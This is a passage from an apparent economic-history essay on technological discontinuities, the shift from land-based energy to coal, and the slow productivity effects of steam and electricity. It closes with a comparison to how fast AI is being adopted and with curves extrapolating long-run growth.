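Cornwall had deep, wet mines and no coal. A large Newcomen engine could burn 12 tons a day. According to the Cornish Mining World Heritage Site's *Engineers and inventors*, the coal came by sea from Bristol and south Wales and then inland on mules, which often doubled its cost. Only about 20 engines were working in the county by 1740. Mine owners who used steam had a strong incentive to save fuel. In 1811 they began to pay for a monthly publication, edited by a mine captain named Joel Lean, that listed the duty, design and working practice of each engine. Lean's reports, which Nuvolari studies in *Data for engineering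 design*, let engineers copy the best engine in the county and made it embarrassing to run the worst. Over the following decades, many Cornish engineers gradually cut the coal bill by raising the pressure, letting the steam expand further in the cylinder and insulating the hot parts.

Costs elsewhere fell at a moderate pace. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, which covers 1800 to 1870, puts the yearly cost of one horsepower at £24 to £25 for Boulton and Watt-type engines. By the 1840s, compound engines, which use the same steam twice, had cut this to just under £15. The 40% saving was valuable to mill-owners, but it took several decades.

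### AI Impacts' survey of jumps

Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on how fast things were improving before. *AI Impacts' Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) measures a jump by extending the earlier trend and counting how many years early the new record came. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years.

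The group calls a jump large if it exceeds 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to stand out. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had a large one. Many of these came from noisy or patchy records, and only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
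- the steamship Great Eastern
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

Three of the ten, the ship and the two cables, date from the age of steam and iron, all after 1850. None of the 38 trends measures yarn, iron or engine efficiency. The closest is cotton ginning, the removal of seeds from raw cotton. AI Impacts credits Eli Whitney's 1793 machine with a jump of 10 to 25 years but does not consider the jump robust.

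The same method can be applied to spinning, although there is no data series for hand spinning before 1760. If output per spinner had been growing by less than about 1% a year, the jenny's 3.2-fold gain equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Output can hardly have grown faster than that, because cotton spinners had changed the spinning wheel little since it came to Europe in the thirteenth century. On the estimates of Maw and colleagues, then, spinning probably made a large jump in the 1760s and 1770s. The later mules did not produce another large jump, because by then people could expect output per spinner to grow by 6% a year.

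AI Impacts' counts are a poor guide to how often jumps happen, because the group looked for cases already suspected of being sudden. It describes its result as a loose upper bound. A third of the trends contained a large, robust jump, but some of those trends cover thousands of years, and the average rate was about one such jump per trend per thousand years. The size of a jump can also depend on the curve fitted to the trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of trend if warships, used as a proxy for all ships, were growing exponentially. They were growing faster than that, and on a hyperbolic curve the same ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

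Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for common features among the large jumps and found that several involved a threshold. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles, by which time they were four times as fast as the liners. Nuclear weapons need a critical mass of material, and they also drew on a newly discovered source of energy and some $23 billion of funding (in 2018 money). Jumps were also far more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to its overall value. The mule's effect on 80-count yarn resembles the aeroplane's effect on ocean crossings, because British spinning had to reach a certain quality before it could compete in fine yarn.

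### From a jump to an acceleration

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check, but spinning fits it well. A jump is therefore some reason to expect more fast progress on the same measure, but much weaker evidence about anything broader.

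Several of the largest jumps had little wider effect. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years, and no larger ship was built for about forty years. The telegraph of 1858 was more than 2,000 years ahead of the previous trend for a short message, but a ship would have been faster for anything over 1,400 words. Munro credits Whitney's gin with the growth of American cotton exports from half a million pounds in 1793 to 120 million in 1820, but AI Impacts finds that American cotton production was growing just as fast before the gin.

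A little arithmetic shows why even a useful jump can disappear in the national total. Suppose that spinning takes 3% of a country's labour (an invented figure) and that a machine multiplies each spinner's output by *m*. The country can then make the same yarn and free a share of its labour equal to

3% × (1 − 1/*m*).

A fivefold gain in spinning productivity frees 2.4% of the country's labour, and a 25-fold gain frees 2.9%. The 370-fold gain from Indian hand spinning to the mule of 1825 frees just under 3%. However much the machine improves, national output gets only a one-time rise of about 3%. Spread over thirty years, that rise adds a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards.

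British cotton escaped this limit in part, because cheap yarn created new demand. Cotton goods rose from 12% of British exports in the late 1790s to 48% in the late 1820s. But the trade still made up no more than 5 to 8% of national output on Munro's estimate, and the price of cloth fell less than the cost of spinning because weaving costs fell more slowly. Between the late 1780s and the late 1820s, the cost of spinning the yarn for one piece of printed cloth fell by 89% after inflation, while the cost of weaving it fell by only a third. Power looms did not spread until the 1820s, and before then the number of handloom weavers grew from about 75,000 to more than 250,000, as plentiful machine-made yarn drew people into the trade.

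## The move from land to coal

The spinning mule let a worker produce far more yarn per hour, but it did not increase the amount of cotton an acre could grow. Before people burned coal on a large scale, the supply of land limited almost everything they made. The historian E. A. Wrigley based his account of the Industrial Revolution on the removal of this limit, and later economists have tried to measure how much it mattered. Their work is the best-quantified case for a regime change.

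### Why land limited everything

All production uses energy, and for most of history nearly all of that energy came from plants. People ate crops, horses and oxen ate fodder, and heat came from wood and charcoal. Wind and water added only a little. Land also supplied most raw materials, including wool, cotton, leather and timber. Even iron depended on land, because ironmasters smelted ore with charcoal. Wrigley, in *The Path to Sustained Growth*, calls these economies organic.

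Plants capture less than 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, and much of what they capture never becomes useful work. A man needs about 1,500 kilocalories a day to stay alive. If he eats 2,500, he has at most 1,000 left for work, and if he eats 3,500, he has at most 2,000. A 40% increase in food therefore doubles the energy he has for work, but a poor harvest cuts it just as steeply.

Growth in such an economy tended to undermine itself. As the population rose, farmers had to plough worse land or work their existing fields harder, and either way each worker eventually produced less. Land used to graze sheep could not also grow grain. In a column for VoxEU, Wrigley explains that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo ruled out prolonged growth because labour and capital could expand indefinitely but land could not. Their reasoning was sound for an economy that ran on plants, but they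 missed the shift to coal, which already supplied more than half of England's energy when Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776.

Coal also comes from plants, but from millions of years of their growth. A ton of coal gives about as much heat as two tons of dry wood, which is roughly what two acres of woodland grow in a year. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, England and Wales burned about 15 million tons of coal a year. Replacing that coal with wood would have taken some 30 million acres of woodland, and the two countries cover only about 37 million acres.

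The table gives Wrigley's estimates of yearly energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules. A petajoule is the heat from burning roughly 36,000 tons of coal.

| Decade | People and draught animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 36 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 11% |
| 1650s | 54 | 22 | 2 | 39 | 33% |
| 1700s | 60 | 22 | 2 | 84 | 50% |
| 1750s | 63 | 23 | 4 | 141 | 61% |
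| 1800s | 76 | 19 | 14 | 409 | 79% |
| 1850s | 118 | 2 | 26 | 1,689 | 92% |

Coal consumption per head roughly doubled every half-century for three hundred years, with no sudden break. Coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century, long before steam engines, and the blog post *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* attributes this to the demand for heat. Households burned coal once builders learned to make chimneys that drew off the smoke. Salt-boilers and dyers could also use it early, because a pan or vat kept the fumes away from the product. Smelting iron with coal took many more decades of trial and error, because impurities in the coal passed into the metal.

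For a long time coal supplied only heat, while motion still came mostly from muscle. The steam engine removed this limit by turning heat into motion, though land transport depended on horses until the railways of the mid-nineteenth century. Wrigley considers the Industrial Revolution complete only when steam had become industry's main source of mechanical power. By his reckoning, the whole transition took about three centuries.

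### Measuring productivity from wages

Energy figures cannot show how much the shortage of land held back output. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated this from real wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for these centuries. Their method rests on the labour demand curve, which relates the wage employers will pay to the number of people at work. On a fixed area of land, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what the last worker adds. In the simplest version of the model,

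*W* = (1 − *α*) × *A* × (*Z* / *L*)^*α*

where *W* is the real wage, *A* is productivity, *Z* is land and *L* is labour. The exponent *α* sets how steeply wages fall as more people share the same land. In logarithms this becomes

log *W* = constant + log *A* − *α* × log *L*

which is a downward-sloping line. A change in population moves the country along the line, and a change in productivity shifts the line itself.

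Between 1300 and 1450 plague halved the English population, and real wages rose. Over the next 150 years the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both had returned almost exactly to where they had been in 1300, which could hardly have happened if productivity had grown in the meantime. During the seventeenth century more people were at work, and wages began to exceed what the earlier relationship between population and wages would predict.

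The researchers needed the line's slope to calculate how far it had shifted. Fitting a line through all the data would give the wrong answer, because rising productivity also makes the population grow. They instead used the Black Death of 1348, which changed the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. They compared wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. They estimated a slope of 0.70, so a 10% fall in the workforce raised wages by about 8%. This assumes that no other large change affected wages between the two decades. They also estimated the slope from the whole period, using a model of how population responds to income, and found a very similar path for productivity.

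Bouscasse and colleagues, in the version published in 2025, estimated that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860, or roughly 0.2% and 0.5% a year. The working paper gives 95% ranges of 1 to 4% a decade for the earlier rate and 3 to 8% for the later one, so the size of this modest acceleration is uncertain. If people worked more days each year, as some historians believe, the estimated rates rise to 3% and 6% a decade.

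The evidence for the first turning point is stronger than the evidence for the second. The researchers estimated the first from the data and found that 1600 was the most likely date, although the simplest version of the model gave only a 60% chance that growth began before 1640. They set the second at 1810 in advance, to represent the Industrial Revolution, so their results cannot confirm that growth changed in that decade.

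### Clark's flat series

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity in England was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. The economic historian Gregory Clark compiled the wage data they used, but he estimates that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

Clark estimated productivity from wages, land rents and the return on capital, weighting each by its share of national income. Everything an economy produces goes to someone as wages, rent or profit. If the average real payment to each worker, acre and machine rises, the same inputs must be producing more.

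The disagreement comes largely from the data and how Clark combined them, not from his formula. When Bouscasse and colleagues put their own prices and weights into the formula, they got almost the same series as before. Clark's 2010 series contained an error, corrected in 2016, that lowered productivity by about 22% between 1540 and 1550. His medieval rents are also very uncertain. Between 1250 and 1500 they fall by 32% in the 2010 series but rise by 45% in the 2016 one. To calculate labour's share of income, he assumed that people worked 300 days a year throughout the six centuries.

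Clark wrote that the swings in his series would be "quite inexplicable" if they were not measurement error. In Robert Allen's separate estimate, farming productivity rose 162% between 1500 and 1850, which also makes a flat series hard to believe. Some lasting gain before the mid-nineteenth century therefore seems well supported, though its size is less certain.

### When land matters less

The full model adds capital, *K*, such as buildings and machines:

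*Y* = *A* × *Z*^*α* × *K*^*β* × *L*^(1 − *α* − *β*)

Here *Y* is total output, and the exponents are the weights of land, capital and labour. The researchers estimate that land's weight in England was 0.54 before 1760 and had fallen to 0.29 by 1860. A weight of 0.54 means that a 1% increase in land raises output by 0.54%. This weight is lower than the slope of 0.70 because the amount of capital also adjusts when the population changes.

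If labour and capital both double while the area of land stays the same, output is multiplied by 2^(1 − *α*) and output per worker by 2^(−*α*). If land's weight *α* is 0.54, output rises by 38% and output per worker falls by 31%. If it is 0.29, output rises by 64% and output per worker falls by 18%.

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If land had kept its old weight in production, this population growth should have pushed wages down sharply. Real wages rose after 1800 instead, so a model that keeps land's weight fixed can explain them only with productivity growth of 16% a decade. When Bouscasse and colleagues let the weight fall, the estimate drops to 5%.

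Land rents are a reason to prefer the lower figure. If the weights were fixed, rents should have risen as fast as total wages. But they rose only modestly after 1760, while labour and capital grew very quickly. The estimated weights imply that total rent fell by about two-thirds relative to total wages.

Changing weights also make the growth of productivity, *A*, depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether one counts labour in days or weeks. The researchers therefore compare how much the techniques of two successive decades would produce from identical inputs, first using the earlier decade's inputs and then the later decade's, and take the geometric mean of the two results.

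The size of the break depends a lot on the model, as successive versions of the work show. None of them has any productivity growth before 1600.

| Version | Earlier growth per decade | Later growth per decade | Productivity in 1850 compared with 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouscasse and colleagues, June 2021 draft | 4% (1600–1810) | 18% (after 1810) | about 440% higher |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, March 2023 draft | 3% (1600–1760) | 6% (1770–1860) | about 130% higher |
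| Bouscasse and colleagues, 2025 article | 2% (1600–1800) | 5% (1810–1860) | 95% higher |

The main model in the 2021 draft included only land and labour, with a fixed weight for land, and the draft concluded that the Industrial Revolution really was revolutionary. In an undated essay on another version, Steinsson, one of the three authors, gave rates of 3% and 4% and called the acceleration minimal. The conclusion changed because the later models attribute much of the faster growth to land's falling importance, whereas the 2021 model attributed it to productivity. The 2025 results are therefore stronger evidence of a regime change than of a burst of invention.

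A smaller weight for land also means that any given rate of productivity growth raises wages more. In the model, higher wages make the population grow, which eventually stops wages from rising further. In a version where days worked vary, productivity growth of 6% a decade would raise wages fourfold in the long run with land's pre-industrial weight of 0.49, and 19-fold with its 1860 weight of 0.22. *Culture and the Great Escape* argues that lasting growth required societies both to move production away from farming and to curb fertility. On the estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, the move away from land could have raised wages a great deal even without a fall in birth rates.

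But their model does not include coal. The researchers infer land's falling weight from rents, wages and capital, and attribute the fall to steam power. Imports of food, cotton and timber could also have held down English rents, by letting the country use land abroad. The model also keeps land's weight constant until the 1760s, because the data on capital start then. Over the two centuries before that, coal's share of energy had already risen from 11% to about 60%. If coal was easing the shortage of land during that period, the benefit appears in the model as productivity growth.

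### A switch between two technologies

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002) shows how an economy could leave a land-bound regime without any sudden invention. In their model, firms can make the same good in two ways. One technology uses land, labour and capital, and the other uses only labour and capital:

*Y*₁ = *A*₁ × *K*^*φ* × *L*^*μ* × *Z*^(1 − *φ* − *μ*)

*Y*₂ = *A*₂ × *K*^*θ* × *L*^(1 − *θ*)

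At first the second technology is too unproductive to use at a profit, so the economy runs on the first. Because the amount of land is fixed, population growth absorbs the gains from better techniques and keeps living standards roughly constant. Meanwhile the second technology improves at a steady rate, and firms begin to adopt it once it can cover its costs at the going wage and return on capital. Workers and capital shift to it over several generations, land loses its importance, and output per head starts to grow.

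Such a switch could surprise people. Suppose the second technology starts at a tenth of the productivity it needs to be profitable and improves by 1% a year. It would take about 230 years to become profitable, and national output would not reflect its progress until then. Growth would then speed up even though neither technology had begun to improve faster.

The model shows that this sequence is possible but does not establish that it happened. Hansen and Prescott assume that the second technology keeps improving while nobody uses it. This assumption makes the switch inevitable and leaves its cause unexplained. But in England, people were burning coal for heat long before growth accelerated, and they learned much of what they knew about mines, furnaces and engines by using them.

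### How much coal mattered

In their 2014 working paper *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke tested coal's importance by comparing the growth of European cities at different distances from coalfields, before and after coal-using technologies became available. Industry might have encouraged people to look for coal nearby, so they also used the location of rocks from the Carboniferous period, which industry could not have affected. Cities close to coal grew faster from about 1800, and the result held when they left out the United Kingdom. They estimated that coal explained at least 60% of the growth in Europe's city populations between 1750 and 1900.

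City populations show where growth happened, but not how much of it coal caused. If mills and workers moved to the coalfields, some of the growth in coal towns was offset by losses elsewhere. The 60% figure is therefore good evidence that coal influenced where industry was located, but weaker evidence of coal's effect on total output.

Clark and David Jacks were more sceptical in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007). They collected prices for coal and firewood and the rents that mine operators paid to landowners for the right to dig. Because these rents were small, they concluded that owning coal reserves added a negligible amount to English incomes. They also found that coal output grew mainly because demand rose, with little help from better mining techniques, and that miners could have expanded it in much the same way before 1760.

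Coal could have benefited England greatly even though landowners earned low rents from it. A landowner can charge only for the advantage of one seam over the next best, and England had many seams. An input relieves a bottleneck when people can use much more of it without driving up its cost, and coal use in England and Wales grew twelvefold between the 1750s and the 1850s. The finding about timing is harder to answer, because if miners could have dug far more coal before 1760, its availability cannot explain why industry began to grow quickly when it did.

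Wrigley's argument holds even if coal did not start the Industrial Revolution. He thinks historians have focused too much on how growth began and too little on why it continued when Smith and Ricardo had good reason to expect it to stop. His comparison with the rest of Europe fits this view. While coal supplied only heat, wood remained cheaper in most of the continent, and few countries copied England, which had long led in coal use. After steam engines made coal a source of motion as well, other countries had a strong reason to adopt it. Between the mid-nineteenth century and 1914, Britain lost most of the economic advantage it had built over two centuries.

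## Why new machines took decades to raise output

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, yet by 1830 steam supplied only as much power in Britain as water did. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates that steam contributed most to British growth after 1850, about 80 years after Watt's patent. The main benefit of electricity took about 40 years to reach American industry. These delays count against predictions that AI will bring a rapid transformation, but they also mean that a small effect in the early years is weak evidence against a large one later.

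### General-purpose technologies

Under the definition Crafts adopts, general-purpose technologies such as steam, electricity and computers have much room for improvement, many uses and many complements. A complement is something that becomes more valuable when used with the technology. Some complements can already be bought. For example, cheaper power makes it worth buying more looms. Others have to be designed before the technology becomes profitable.

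High-pressure steam engines burned much less coal than Watt's, but they needed stronger boilers. Textile mills could not run them economically until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Long-distance steamships had to wait for cheap, high-quality steel in the 1880s. Before then, heavier hulls and large stores of coal left too little room for cargo. Factories also needed new layouts, workers who could run and repair the equipment, and suppliers who could make the parts.

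The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises later work by Crafts, lists three reasons for the delay. The technology improves in small steps, the equipment becomes cheaper only gradually, and firms take time to reorganise. The first two explain most of steam's delay, while the third matters more for electricity.

### Steam's contribution to growth

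Growth accounting divides the growth of output among its sources. To find steam's part in the growth of output per worker, Crafts added two effects:

growth from steam = *s* × growth of steam capital per worker + yearly saving from cheaper steam power

Here *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of steam equipment, and the saving is a percentage of national output. Between 1850 and 1870, stationary-engine horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, and the engines' owners received 1.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same twenty years, the falling cost of a horsepower saved resources worth 1.2% of output, or another 0.06 points a year. Stationary engines therefore added about 0.12 points a year. Crafts made equivalent calculations for railways and steamships.

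| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam horsepower per worker rose by 4.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, faster than between 1870 and 1910. But engine owners received only 0.1% of national income in the earlier period, so even this rapid growth added almost nothing to total output. By 1830, engines still made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital.

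Steam power spread slowly at first because it was expensive. In a typical Lancashire mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water power remained competitive for many uses. The cost then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910, as engineers adopted higher steam pressures. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

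Crafts's growth accounts imply that output per worker rose by about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873. At its peak, steam contributed 0.41 percentage points a year, roughly a third of that growth. Some economists would attribute less of it to steam. Robert Fogel, who studied American railways, argued that only a new technology's cost savings should count, because the money invested in it would have earned a normal return elsewhere. By that method, steam's peak contribution falls to 0.21 points.

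The figures leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other activities without its owners being paid for them. These were probably small before 1850, because inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. They may have been larger after 1850, because the Corliss engine, first installed in Britain in 1861, gave a smoother flow of power and made it easier to concentrate manufacturing in big plants. Including spillovers would therefore probably increase the estimate of steam's effect but not show the effect starting earlier.

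Growth accounting does not show what Britain would have done without steam, because Crafts measured only how much newer steam engines saved over older ones. Water power grew by only 40% between 1830 and 1870, while steam power grew more than twelvefold, which suggests that water could not have replaced steam at anything like the same cost. Steam's small yearly contribution to growth is therefore compatible with Wrigley's view that coal and steam removed a limit on growth, but not with the idea that Watt's engine started the acceleration of the late eighteenth century.

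Technology as a whole contributed much more to growth in output per worker than steam did. Crafts (2004) found in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* that technical change, including the improvements built into new equipment, accounted for the entire acceleration in output per worker. Most of the early acceleration must have come from machines and methods other than steam.

### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

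In most American factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machinery. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the whole network turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop a room or even the entire factory. The shafts also determined the factory's layout, because machines had to stand in rows parallel to them.

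Manufacturers began using electric motors around 1883 and changed their factories in three stages. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so one motor might drive more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. In the final stage, known as unit drive, they removed the shafts and put a motor on each machine. The stages overlapped for decades. Driving machines in groups remained common through the First World War, and a few old plants still ran their long shafts from a motor in the 1960s.

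The figures below are each power source's share of the capacity for driving factory machinery. They come from Devine's earlier report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 7% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 3% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 1% |

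Energy savings gave factories little reason to switch to electric motors. Using one motor to drive a group of machines typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up at most about 3% of a product's cost, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, required more spending on motors because each had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Together, they might need five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the group.

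The larger gain came from the layout. Without shafts, a manager could arrange machines in the order of the work, move them when the product changed, and use floor space that had been usable only for storage. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same machinery, space and workers. Crocker had also co-founded a company that made electric motors, and satisfied customers were the most likely to report, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

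In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) asked why a technology as useful as electricity took so long to spread. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reprints a passage in which he attributed much of the delay in factories to old plants that still worked well enough to make replacing them unprofitable.

Devine's horsepower figures support this explanation. The capacity of steam engines that drove machinery directly rose from 8.0 million horsepower in 1899 to 12.0 million in 1909, and was still 11.5 million in 1919. Until then, electricity gained share mainly because manufacturers chose it when they added capacity. They did not retire the old engines on a large scale until the 1920s, when direct steam capacity fell by 40%.

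Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. Between 1919 and 1929, output rose by 64%, although hours worked fell by 5% and capital grew by only 8%. Electric motors already supplied more than half of factories' power at the start of that decade, so electricity's share of power was a poor guide to how much factories had gained from it.

Electricity was not the only cause. Devine also points to the rise of large firms run by salaried managers. Henry Ford, for example, cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Ford's methods and electric motors reinforced each other, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also reject a purely technological explanation of the surge and contrast American electrification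 with Britain's.

### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. He expected computers to raise productivity once firms had reorganised around them.

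Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, doubted that there had been a paradox and suggested that the real puzzle was why people had expected so much from information technology. Comparable figures in his 2004 paper show that information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, already more than steam contributed at its peak. Its contribution rose to 0.87 points in 1991–1995 and 1.79 points in 1996–2001.

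Part of the gap between computers and steam comes from measurement. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and nobody has adjusted steam engine prices as thoroughly. By Crafts's rough estimate, this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to the figure for computers. Without it, computers would be at about 0.5 points in 1974–1990, still ahead of steam.

Growth in output per worker rose from 1.36% a year in 1974–1990 to 2.43% in 1996–2001, which fits David's prediction. But the faster growth did not last, and economists still disagree about why. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) mentions weak demand after the financial crisis and Robert Gordon's argument that inventors have used up the easiest improvements. The rise in growth from a general-purpose technology can thus be temporary.

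The lags also seem to have shortened, from 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and fewer for computers. But three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the length of each lag depends on the starting date. Steam's lag is almost 140 years if counted from Newcomen's engines of 1712. There is also selection bias. Economists call steam and electricity general-purpose technologies because they eventually raised output, but a technology that never will can look much the same in its early decades.

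### Wages during the wait

Output per worker rose during the early Industrial Revolution, but real wages barely rose. Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the English working class in 1845. Allen argues that wages began to keep up with productivity only around the middle of the nineteenth century.

Allen argues that the gains went to the owners of capital. The new techniques needed machines, mills and mines, which raised the demand for capital and its owners' profits. The owners reinvested much of those profits, and once there was enough capital for each worker, wages could rise too.

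Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to population growth instead, and their explanation requires no change in capital's share. In their model, wages fall by about 5% if the population grows by 10% in a decade, capital keeps pace, and land has its pre-1760 weight of 0.54. Productivity growth of 2% a decade is not enough to offset that fall.

Comparing wages with output is one way to choose between the two explanations. If the weights in the model stay fixed, wages remain a constant share of output per worker, so population growth should hold both down together. Allen's explanation predicts that output per worker grows faster than wages. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that British output per head rose by about 30% between the 1760s and the 1830s. If wages did not rise in those years, population growth cannot be the whole explanation.

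It is not certain that wages stagnated until about 1840, as Allen argues. Bouscasse and colleagues use a series of wages for unskilled building workers that is flat in the eighteenth century but rises sharply after 1800. Some of the gap between output per head and daily wages may also come from people working more days a year, which raises output but not the daily wage. Allen's explanation fits better if wages did stagnate until about 1840, and the population explanation is stronger if the stagnation was mostly over by 1800.

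Averages also hide large differences between trades. Handloom weavers' trade had grown with machine spinning, but their earnings collapsed when power looms spread, and Kishtainy reports that many survived by working 18 hours a day. Following the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, he calls it a displacement effect when machines take over tasks that people used to do, and a reinstatement effect when new tasks, such as maintaining the machines, create work. The reinstatement effect grew stronger in the second half of the nineteenth century and helped raise wages.

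Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not an example of a new technology doing major harm to workers' living standards. This is reasonable for the average worker if population growth explains most of the pause, but handloom weavers fared much worse than the average.

### Whether AI will take as long

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the same pattern. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up adoption, which depends on how quickly people, firms and institutions change their habits and rules.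 They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They cite the electrification of factories as a precedent and expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades.

One reply is that AI can spread faster because it is software. A manufacturer in 1900 had to buy motors, rewire the building and perhaps abandon a working steam engine, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI. Kishtainy thinks that, if computers are a guide, AI may affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though not necessarily by as much as optimists hope.

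A bolder reply is that AI may do some of the reorganising itself. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system can write software, draft new procedures and help train staff. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies gradually, but adds that AI could also be a revolutionary technology if it ultimately supplants human labour. A firm that no longer relied on people for a task would not have to retrain them or fit the work around them.

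Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the first reply. Old factories delayed electrification, and modern firms are similarly held back by contracts, databases, job descriptions and approval rules, which installing a program does not change. The second reply is harder to dismiss because it concerns the reorganising itself. Still, once a new procedure is drafted, somebody must have the authority to impose it, accept responsibility when it fails, and persuade customers and regulators to trust it.

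In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question, according to August 2026 reports by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. That is about six points a year, compared with about 2.4 points a year for electricity's share of factory power between 1899 and 1919. AI therefore appears to be spreading more than twice as fast, but the measures differ. The survey counts a firm that uses AI only to draft letters the same way as one that has rebuilt its operations around it. A similar survey in 1895 would have counted a mill that used a new motor to turn its old shafts.

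*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A year earlier, 27% were. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These results rely on the companies' own answers, and profit is an imperfect measure of productivity because competition can lead companies to pass the gains on to customers.

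Software development should be a favourable case for AI, because both the tool and the product are software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Testing, deciding what to build and finding users presumably still took time, so most of the gain in coding did not reach anyone outside the firm.

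The fast spread of AI so far supports the first reply, but the share of companies reporting profits is flat, which gives no sign that AI is doing much of the reorganising. These figures fit the lag that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they cannot show whether it will last five years or forty, because short and long lags both begin with wide use and little extra output. American factories were in a similar position in 1909, when electricity supplied a quarter of their power and the surge in productivity was still a decade away.

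## Three ways to extend the long record of growth

To judge whether growth could rise tenfold again, forecasters often look beyond the decades of steam and electricity to estimates of world output since prehistoric times. They disagree about which curve fits these estimates. Three curves each match much of the past but imply very different futures.

| Curve | How growth behaved in the past | What follows if the pattern continues |
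|---|---|---|
| Growth modes | Long periods at one constant rate, with rare switches to a much faster one | Another switch, perhaps within a century, after which output doubles in days or weeks |
| One accelerating process | Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger | Output heads for infinity around 2047 |
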